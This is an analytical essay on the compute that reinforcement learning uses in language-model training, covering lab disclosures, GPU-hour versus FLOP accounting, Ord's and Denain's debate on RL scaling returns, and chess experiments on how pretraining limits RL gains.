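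RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because it spends much of its time generating text. In pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole document already exists, but it has to generate a rollout one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. The chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token, and it does little arithmetic each time unless it is working on many rollouts together. Rollouts also differ greatly in length, which can leave chips idle while the longest ones finish. Xiaomi's engineers reduce this idle time by pausing unfinished rollouts once enough others have finished to fill a batch, then resuming them in the next round.

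Xiaomi's cost breakdown allows a rough check. Updates take about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating rollouts, yet the two cost almost the same. If each generated token went through one update, Xiaomi got about a third as much arithmetic per dollar from rollouts as from updates.

When RL runs at lower utilisation than pretraining, a disclosure in GPU-hours can make RL's share of compute look much larger than it is in FLOP. R1-Zero's 3.75% is a ratio of GPU-hours. With RL utilisation of 5% to 20%, and Epoch AI's figure of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining DeepSeek-V3, the ratio in FLOP is only about 0.6% to 2.4%. Similarly, if a laboratory uses 50 million GPU-hours for pretraining at 25% utilisation and another 50 million for RL at 10%, RL accounts for half the GPU-hours but 29% of the FLOP. If RL utilisation is 3%, its share of the FLOP falls to 11%.

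xAI and Cursor both wrote only of "compute", so their claims of parity could refer to either measure. For judging how much room is left, GPU-hours are the better guide, since a laboratory pays for chips by the hour whether or not they are busy. A laboratory whose RL already takes half its GPU-hours can't grow RL tenfold by shifting chips away from pretraining, and has to find a larger total budget. One whose RL takes half the FLOP has probably passed that point.

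Low utilisation also leaves some room for growth without new chips. If engineers raised RL utilisation from 5% to 15%, the same GPU-hours would produce three times as many rollouts and updates. Utilisation has an upper limit, so such gains can be repeated only a few times, but a lab early in that process has more potential RL compute than you would expect from its budget.

### Research compute outside the final run

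Each of these figures describes the training of a single model, usually the run that produced the released version. Denain and Wu looked at what share of a company's research compute goes to such runs. They had an earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and added two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which had to disclose their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

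For the Chinese companies, they divided each published model's estimated FLOP by the FLOP a chip performs per hour at the assumed utilisation to get GPU-hours. They then multiplied by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and compared the total with the company's reported spending. To allow for development time, they matched each spending period with models released about a quarter later.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share on final training runs |
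|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share comes largely from its video models. Without them, the share falls to about 12%, though this is somewhat too low because the company's total spending still includes video research. All three estimates have wide margins of error, but in each case most of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, and models the company never released.

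Before a lab starts its final run, it needs trial runs to find out which tasks are at the right difficulty, which graders a model can cheat, and which recipe stays stable. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the longest run used less than a quarter of the project's GPU-hours. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on work other than final runs, but the share that went to RL is unknown. If a tenth went to RL experiments, they cost about $450 million, nearly as much as all of OpenAI's final runs that year, including pretraining.

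A lab could therefore have spent heavily on RL even while RL made up a small share of the training compute for every model it released. This makes a low RL share weaker evidence of an untapped opportunity, because the lab may already have tried larger runs or other domains and found that they didn't help enough. Experiments may also account for a different share of a lab's arithmetic operations than of its spending, since Denain and Wu note that research jobs tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

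Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives much larger sums but no more detail about RL. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion, and training, research and internal use took at least an estimated $5.93 billion. The company treats its chips as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides them. A tenth of the $5.93 billion would be about $590 million in six months, so Anthropic could easily afford the "hundreds of millions" that Amodei predicted for RL, but the filing doesn't show whether it spends that much.

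The labs' total compute has grown so fast that even recent figures go out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, and that it used roughly half its compute for research and training in 2025. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could supply the GPU-hours for the whole R1-Zero run in under four minutes. A lab growing at that rate would quadruple its RL compute every year even if RL's share of its total compute stayed the same.

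### What the figures leave out

None of these disclosures breaks down RL compute by domain, although the dispute depends on it. xAI said that it had expanded its training data from mainly mathematics and coding to "many more domains", but it didn't name them or give proportions. Grok 4 is therefore not proof that RL already covers most kinds of work. Cursor's figures are for coding.

How a lab distributes its RL compute across domains could matter more than the total. If a lab spent 50 million GPU-hours on RL, as much as on pretraining, and put 90% of them into mathematics and code, it would have 5 million left for other domains. Spread evenly over 100 domains, that would be 50,000 hours each, half of what DeepSeek had spent on R1-Zero by January 2025.

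RL compute can also reach a model through its training data. A laboratory can train a new model to imitate successful rollouts from an earlier one, in either pretraining or post-training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only 5,000 GPU-hours, about 0.2% of its total, but it included reasoning distilled from DeepSeek's R1 series, and V3's total excludes the GPU-hours that produced that reasoning. If a laboratory puts such rollouts into pretraining, the compute for learning from them counts as pretraining, even though RL produced them. The disclosures give no figure for this reuse, so a reported RL share can understate how much RL contributed to a model.

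Training on live use makes RL compute even harder to estimate. Cursor serves new versions of Composer to its customers, uses their reactions as rewards, and releases an improved version several times a day. The rollouts are ordinary customer requests, which a company would normally count as a cost of serving its product. When labs train this way, estimates based only on training runs miss the RL compute that is counted in the inference budget.

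## What the next tenfold increase in compute would cost and return

A tenfold increase in RL compute adds little to the cost of training while RL is a small part of it, but adds a great deal once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that the large labs were close to that point, and that each tenfold increase improved models too little to justify scaling RL much further. His arithmetic on cost is sound, but his estimate of the return is less certain because he had to read it from a few points on OpenAI's charts.

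### The price of a tenfold increase

If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes r units, multiplying RL compute by ten raises total training compute from 1 + r to 1 + 10r, a factor of (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL compute before, relative to pretraining | RL compute after | Total compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10 times | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 9.2 |

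The first two tenfold increases give a lab 100 times as much RL compute for slightly less than double the total compute. The third multiplies total compute by 5.5, and after that the total grows almost as fast as RL compute.

Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train. If RL accounted for half of that, a version with ten times the RL would cost roughly $2.7 billion at the same prices. Another tenfold increase would bring the cost to about $25 billion, and a third to about $245 billion. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. A company spending at that rate could pay for the first increase. The second would take more than half of its yearly compute spending, and it could not afford the third.

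### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

Josh You of Epoch AI anticipated this change in May 2025. OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, released four months apart, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. He reasoned that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest runs by 2026 and then have to slow to their growth rate.

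He illustrated this with Epoch AI's early estimate of DeepSeek-R1's RL compute, which was about 170 times less than the largest runs used. At those growth rates, a gap of that size would close in 8 to 15 months. The R1 estimate was probably much too high, in which case the gap was larger and would close around the middle of 2026.

By their own accounts, xAI reached parity sooner and Cursor reached it by February 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they have. In autumn 2025, Ord thought that all three were short of parity but probably close.

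Once RL has caught up, its compute can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 20 to 25 months, compared with the four months between o1 and o3. Falling chip prices would shorten the wait somewhat.

You also thought progress in reasoning models might slow at this point. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis of how long a task AI models can complete, similarly projected a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable part of compute spending. At Anthropic, at least, progress has sped up. The evaluation non-profit METR found that capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating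 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. That fits a possibility You himself had raised, that progress in reasoning models could continue after compute growth slowed if better data and algorithms had driven most of it.

### How Ord estimated the return

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. One shows accuracy rising with RL compute, and the other shows it rising with inference compute, the computation the trained model uses to answer. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the slopes of the two lines.

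Over the hundredfold range of compute in each chart, more inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added roughly half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Ord concludes that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference (two tenfold increases) takes 10,000 times as much RL compute (four tenfold increases).

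He then checks this against OpenAI's chart for o3, which uses another version of AIME. Accuracy on that chart rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, close to the 16.5 on the earlier chart.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded up, and the rounding matters because the slope is part of an exponent, so a small error in it changes the compute estimate substantially. Climbing from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times as much compute at 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and about 7,400 times as much at 15.5 points.

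Under Ord's rule, ten times as much RL compute raises a model's score about as much as tripling its inference compute. A model trained with ten times the RL should therefore reach the same score with about a third of the reasoning tokens. OpenAI's comparison of o1 with o3 shows such a reduction. But o3 may also have had better training data and a better recipe, in which case the extra compute accounts for only part of the reduction.

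GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench, a set of software problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, and Ord's tenfold figure is what one would expect from his rule, so the comparison can't test the rule.

Ord's most striking but least secure estimate is that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord cites two earlier estimates, one of them from a study of board games, that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. His own rule equates that with a millionfold increase in RL compute. He calculates that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five more data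 centres of the same size.

| Step in the argument | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the inference takes accuracy from 20% to 80% | o1 chart, with similar slopes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME and OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Measured on a few benchmarks |
| 100 times the RL takes accuracy from 33% to 66% | o1 chart | Measured on one benchmark |
| 10,000 times the RL matches 100 times the inference | Extension of the o1 line, then the o3 chart | Roughly measured, for one developer and one contest |
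| GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute | Threefold saving in tokens | Guess |
| 1,000 times the inference matches 100 times the pretraining | Two earlier estimates | Borrowed from other settings |
| A GPT-sized step takes a millionfold increase in RL | Combination of the rows above | Guess, which Ord calls an educated one |

Ord bases his near-term forecast mainly on the measured steps and the budget arithmetic. In October 2025 he expected that ten times more RL might bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. The November paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, allows for "another jump or two" from a 10- or 100-fold increase. He wrote that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling" would come after that.

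### How little information a rollout provides

Ord connects the shallow slope to how little a model learns about its mistakes from RL. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, which his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts at no more than 16 bits early on and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most 1 bit for an entire rollout.

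With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, one bit per rollout is 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For tasks that take a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less. A task provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, the average result carries about 0.08 bits. Dwarkesh Patel stresses this loss at low success rates and argues that RL provides far less information per sample for most of training.

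These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord qualifies them. A grader can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Some information is also more useful than the rest. It nearly always helps to know whether a program works, but it rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

A low rate of information also doesn't explain a shallow slope by itself. If RL always needed 30,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic chart but just as steep. The low rate would make the slope shallower only if that ratio grew during training.

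Longer rollouts can make scores rise more slowly with compute. Suppose a model's average rollout grows in proportion to the number of rollouts it has completed. Total tokens then grow with the square of that number, so ten times as many rollouts take 100 times the compute. A score that rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in rollouts would rise by only half that amount with each tenfold increase in compute. Rollouts do tend to lengthen. Ord notes that DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem in its first version and 23,000 in the version of May 2025. A lab can limit this growth by penalising length, as Meta did, so RL scores don't always have to rise this slowly with compute.

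### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Some of RL's benefit appears only when the trained model reasons for longer, so the developer or customer pays for it each time the model is used. Ord tried to isolate this benefit by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor, which he assumes was its base. The newer model's reasoning chains were about 30 times longer. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, he attributes 6 percentage points of the improvement to RL at equal reasoning length and 28 points to longer reasoning. He attributes 63% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock AIME to longer reasoning.

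Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had suggested that about half of the gain came from training and half from longer answers. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its separate reasoning mode off, to its predecessor. But the newer model still wrote answers about twice as long, so their estimate counted some of the benefit of length as a benefit of training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have differed from its predecessor in more than its reasoning training, which weakens both their estimate and Ord's. Ord points out that a better base model would make RL's contribution even smaller.

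RL accounts for more than 8% of the gain on the mock AIME, because it also taught the newer model to make good use of chains 30 times as long, which the older model had not learned to do. The split is more useful for working out who pays. The lab pays once for RL at equal length, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

Newer models may need less RL for each increase in reasoning length. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that stop improving at about the longest reasoning they were trained on from models that keep improving well beyond it. Tillman puts o1 and R1 in the first group and thinks labs began to build the second kind only in the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

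If he is right, inference becomes even more attractive compared with RL, as Ord would expect, but RL also needs less compute. A lab could train on rollouts of 100,000 tokens and still get a model that works productively for millions, without generating million-token rollouts that each provide a single bit of information.

### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord for Epoch AI in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepting much of Ord's argument. He agrees that more inference is often more efficient than more RL for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. He also agrees that when RL makes new tasks possible, it does so largely by letting the model make good use of longer outputs.

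Denain first questions the data, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts have few points, and outsiders don't know the details that such trends often depend on. The axis problem is smaller than Denain suggests, because Ord's paper version reproduces an o1 chart with relative compute figures that confirm the hundredfold range. The other problems remain, and everything known about the slope of RL at this scale comes from one company's results on one mathematics contest.

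Denain's stronger objection is that better recipes change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as a GRPO recipe on comparable tests. Doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold increase in RL compute to 100-fold, the same as for inference, and the millionfold increase to 1,000-fold.

But frontier labs probably didn't have such an easy improvement available. The GRPO recipe in that study became unstable, so it is a weak baseline, and the study's runs were far smaller than o3's. Denain thinks that OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL while it was a small part of the cost, and that later improvements in tasks, environments and algorithms probably made the slope steeper. That is plausible, but no lab has published a newer curve to show it.

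He also points out that after o3, labs spent much of their effort bringing RL to new domains instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and code. A trend line for AIME scores can't show how much a model would gain from its first serious training on spreadsheets or customer service.

Denain's case is better documented on the cost of inference. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same range in a large collection of benchmark prices and attributes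 the decline to market forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms.

At the fast end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would therefore cost $500 two years later. Denain warns that the trend may slow because very small models may never become good general agents. He also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models trained to imitate larger ones. His argument also doesn't change Ord's slope. Falling prices help people who can wait a year for a capability, but anyone who needs it when it is new still pays the initial price.

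### What has happened since

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, two months after Ord's essay. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the model scored 70.9% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5. It scored 52.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1 a month earlier. Gains in coding were smaller, from 50.8% to 55.6% on SWE-Bench Pro.

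A better base model probably explains little of this. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. OpenAI later published a chart of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

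GPT-5.2 is therefore good evidence that post-training could still improve models substantially when Ord wrote. That is consistent with his view, since he had allowed for another jump or two. It doesn't show whether his slope was right, because OpenAI didn't disclose how much RL compute the model used or how much of its improvement came from better environments and longer reasoning. The model improved far more in professional work than in coding, which fits Denain's argument about new domains.

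The models of 2026 are harder to use as a test because pretraining also improved. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's internal code. He writes that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76, and that pretraining accelerated steeply during 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is partly a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. Unless the shape is entirely an artefact, outsiders can't attribute OpenAI's 2026 gains to RL alone.

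As Ord forecast, a lab whose RL has reached parity can no longer get ten times the RL by adding a few percent to its training budget. The next increase could still be worth buying, even with the returns Ord estimated. For a model on Grok 4's scale, ten times the RL would add about $2.2 billion to the training cost and, by his rule, cut the tokens needed for a given result by two-thirds. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. If the saving applied to all of that work, it would cover the $2.2 billion in about eight months. Real savings would be smaller, because not all serving costs come from reasoning, and customers would spend some of the savings on harder problems.

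A tenfold increase also takes little extra compute in domains that have had little training. If a lab divides its compute equally between pretraining and RL, and gives 1% of its RL compute to legal work, ten times as much legal training would raise its total compute by only 4.5%. The lab could repeat this in other neglected domains, though doing it in ten such domains would add 45%. For this lab, Ord's "end of the line" applies to a tenfold increase across all of RL, and much less to a tenfold increase in a single domain that has had little training.

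## How the base model limits what reinforcement learning can add

If the base model causes an RL run to level off, a laboratory can get more out of RL by pretraining a better base model. Llama 4 Scout's higher ceiling suggests this, but Scout differed from the smaller model in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Jingyan Shen, Ang Li and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining on small chess models. They took ten versions of a 20-million-parameter model that had received different amounts of pretraining, and put them all through the same finetuning and RL recipe on the same tasks. They estimated that the versions' performance would level off at between 12% and 47% of test puzzles solved. Pretraining loss, which here measures how badly a model predicts moves in games it hasn't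 seen, accounted for 90% of the variation in these ceilings, and versions with lower loss had higher ceilings.

Only the runs at this size were long enough to estimate a ceiling. Each run on a larger model would have needed roughly ten times as much RL compute.

### Why chess

With language models, an experiment like this costs too much to repeat at many sizes, and the pretraining text is so varied that it's hard to tell whether a model learned something from it or from RL. Chess is much simpler. The models need only 81 tokens, a program can check every move exactly, and even small models play reasonably well. Researchers can also measure the probability a model gives to each legal move and see how RL changes it.

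Shen and colleagues trained chess models in the usual stages of language-model training. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from Lichess, after removing every game that contained a position from the puzzles used later. Supervised finetuning then taught the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing one, so their reasoning consists of chess moves instead of words. The RL stage used GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle, and each rollout received a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise. They ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

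### A joint law for pretraining and RL

To cover all 36 combinations with one formula, Shen and colleagues tied their log-linear approximation to measures of pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the model's pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty after C FLOP of RL. N is its number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it was pretrained on, and L is its pretraining loss. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOP. When C = C_ref, the last bracket is zero, so f(L) is the model's score at that point. The slope, g(N, T), is how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

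The two functions have these forms:

f(L) = 0.03 + 130 × e^(−12.85 × L)

g(N, T) = a + b × log₁₀ T + c × log₁₀ N

Because f is exponential, a small improvement in pretraining loss makes a large difference after RL. The table applies the fitted curves to three losses chosen for illustration. (The curve for scores before RL fits much more loosely than the one for scores after it.)

| Pretraining loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Gain from RL |
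|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points |

The best of these models starts almost three times as high as the worst and also gains about three times as much from RL. Better pretraining therefore raises both the starting performance and the gain from RL.

How much a model gains from additional RL compute depends mainly on how much data it was pretrained on. In the fits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. This pattern did not hold on the easiest puzzles, because the stronger models were already close to their plateaus.

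The law's typical error was about 2 points on runs that weren't used to fit it. When the researchers left every run of the largest model out of the fit, the error rose to nearly 5 points. They treat this as their best estimate of how far off the law could be for models slightly larger than those they tested.

They also ran a partial check outside chess. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each version the same finetuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and versions with more pretraining improved faster. But loss fell as the amount of pretraining data grew, so this check can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more data. It also used only one model size, so it didn't test how the law accounts for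 size in language models.

### How much of a budget should go to RL

Since pretraining and RL compete for the same chips, Shen and colleagues also looked for the best split of a fixed compute budget between them. They started RL from earlier and later pretraining checkpoints and compared the scores at equal total compute. With small budgets, it was better to keep pretraining, because extra RL couldn't make up for a weak start. As the budget grew, the best split shifted towards RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share that gave the best results rose from 5% to 32%.

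They then used the fitted law to find the best share across budgets and model sizes, including some they hadn't trained. It rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. A range of splits scores within half a point of the best one, but that range moves up as the budget grows.

These are shares of FLOP, not of GPU-hours. At the utilisation in the earlier example, 25% for pretraining and 10% for RL, an RL run that uses 28% of the FLOP takes about 49% of the GPU-hours. A laboratory that divides its chip time equally between pretraining and RL could therefore be close to the split that worked best in chess.

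By this measure, some large developers had room to increase RL. A 28% RL share means spending 39% as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was spending about 5% as much on post-training as on pretraining, and that Google had probably spent less than 5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch.

The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the search behind the law stopped at 10²¹ FLOP, and pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3,000 times that. Shen and colleagues warn that the trend may change in larger models. Doubling the pretraining data also removes about 38% of the data-dependent part of the loss in chess, compared with about 18% in the usual estimate for language, so the best split for a language model could be quite different. And the smaller chess models probably did worse than they should have, because the researchers'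 finetuning code left out an intended adjustment for long sequences.

The best split of compute between pretraining and RL also depends on the goal. For pass@16, which measures whether at least one of 16 attempts is correct, RL did little for the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse. More pretraining was often the better use of compute for that goal.

### Whether RL finds new solutions

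That difference between pass@1 and pass@16 is central to a dispute about what RL can teach. RL may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If so, RL can't extend the base model's range of solutions, and a laboratory that wants to extend it has to improve pretraining or supply solutions from elsewhere.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argue that the base model limits what reinforcement learning (RL) can add. They compared base models with RL-trained versions across several model families, sizes and RL algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models matched or beat them when both had many attempts. The researchers conclude that the base model already contained all the trained model's reasoning paths, and that training removed some other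 correct ones.

A made-up example with two problems shows how both results can hold at once.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 10% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

After RL the model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

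However, pass@k at large k can overstate what the base model can solve if the grader checks only the final answer, because lucky guesses count as correct. A base model with a 0.5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt would get it at least once in 256 attempts about 72% of the time, even without a valid solution.

In chess, Shen and colleagues could measure how RL changed the probability of every legal move. They first tested whether RL only sharpens the finetuned model's preferences, which would mean raising each move's probability to some power and rescaling. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and the last one is correct. Squaring and rescaling gives about 73%, 26% and 0.3%. Such sharpening never changes the order of the moves, so it can only make an unlikely correct move less likely. RL did sharpen preferences on average, but sharpening explained the changes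 only moderately well, and its amount varied a lot between positions.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already preferred while the correct one stayed outside the top three. These mixed effects help explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 hardly moved. One likely cause of the strengthened wrong moves is that a puzzle on which every rollout fails gives no training signal, so what the model learns from other puzzles can reinforce a wrong move there.

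The finding counts against the idea that RL is only sharpening, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. A model that gives a move a 4% probability would choose it at least once in 16 attempts about 48% of the time, and almost certainly in 256. So by the standard of pass@256, RL made an existing solution more likely. The models also improved faster at proposing and choosing moves than at looking ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves.

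Other experiments have found that RL can do more than amplify abilities the base model already has. Shen and colleagues cite work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which RL combined skills from pretraining into new ones, and work by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which models suddenly learned to solve some problems and failed completely on others. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher pass@256 as well as pass@1 for models built on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. Its method first samples many attempts to find problems at or beyond the limit of the model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems, and RL makes the new reasoning reliable.

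This is good evidence that post-training as a whole can take a model beyond what its base model can do, but weaker evidence that RL alone can, because the teacher supplied part of the missing reasoning. A developer of small models can use a stronger model as the teacher. A frontier laboratory may not have one, in which case it would need human experts or some other source of good solutions, which adds to the cost of each new domain.

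The pattern in chess may not hold for large models, since Muse Spark's pass@16 on its training tasks rose along with pass@1. But Yue and colleagues found that base models needed far more than 16 attempts to catch up with RL-trained models.

The difference between amplification and discovery matters less for long tasks, because making familiar steps more reliable can produce an ability that nobody would have found by sampling the base model. Suppose a task has 200 steps that must all go right, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it will complete the task about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises reliability on each step to 99%, the model will succeed 13% of the time. So even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right about short problems, RL could still add a great deal in domains where work consists of many steps the model can already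 do, but not reliably.

### Two kinds of evidence from OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly built its reasoning models from o1 through the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which is the best-known evidence of how far RL can take one base model. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of gains entirely to post-training and greater RL compute. If they are right, a base model from 2024 still had room for large improvements at the end of 2025.

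OpenAI hasn't confirmed the report, and outsiders have reached different conclusions about the base models from prices and tests of factual knowledge. The starting point for RL probably also changed over time. Kourabi and Patel write that OpenAI collects data from its training programmes and feeds it into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which a model continues to learn from selected data. Later models could therefore begin RL with knowledge that earlier models had gained through RL, even if they shared the same pretraining.

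The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026, as log-perplexity, measure its base models more directly. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At each position in a text, the model gives some probability p to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all positions, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

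OpenAI measured its models on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). The last two columns assume natural logarithms, the usual convention. The typical probability is a geometric average.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
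| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

Microsoft tested its model on the same data with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so the scores can be compared. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, places the model near the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

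Pachocki presents these numbers as the main measure of a model's underlying intelligence, and describes RL as one of several ways to bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. He says GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, which led OpenAI to strengthen that ability and build its reasoning models. This is close to the amplification view. But he acknowledges that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, so the numbers can't be used to measure how much RL has added.

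According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5 and the much later GPT-5.5 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without training it as a reasoning model, so GPT-5.5's large advantage in reasoning and agentic work probably comes mostly from post-training. Scores are also nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which supports the same conclusion.

However, that flat stretch may hide some progress in pretraining. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divided the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to guess. A model as good as GPT-4 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, so an unchanged score would mean the model had improved. The test set is also small, and Google DeepMind researchers quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity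 Score to Set AI Safety Limits* point out that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

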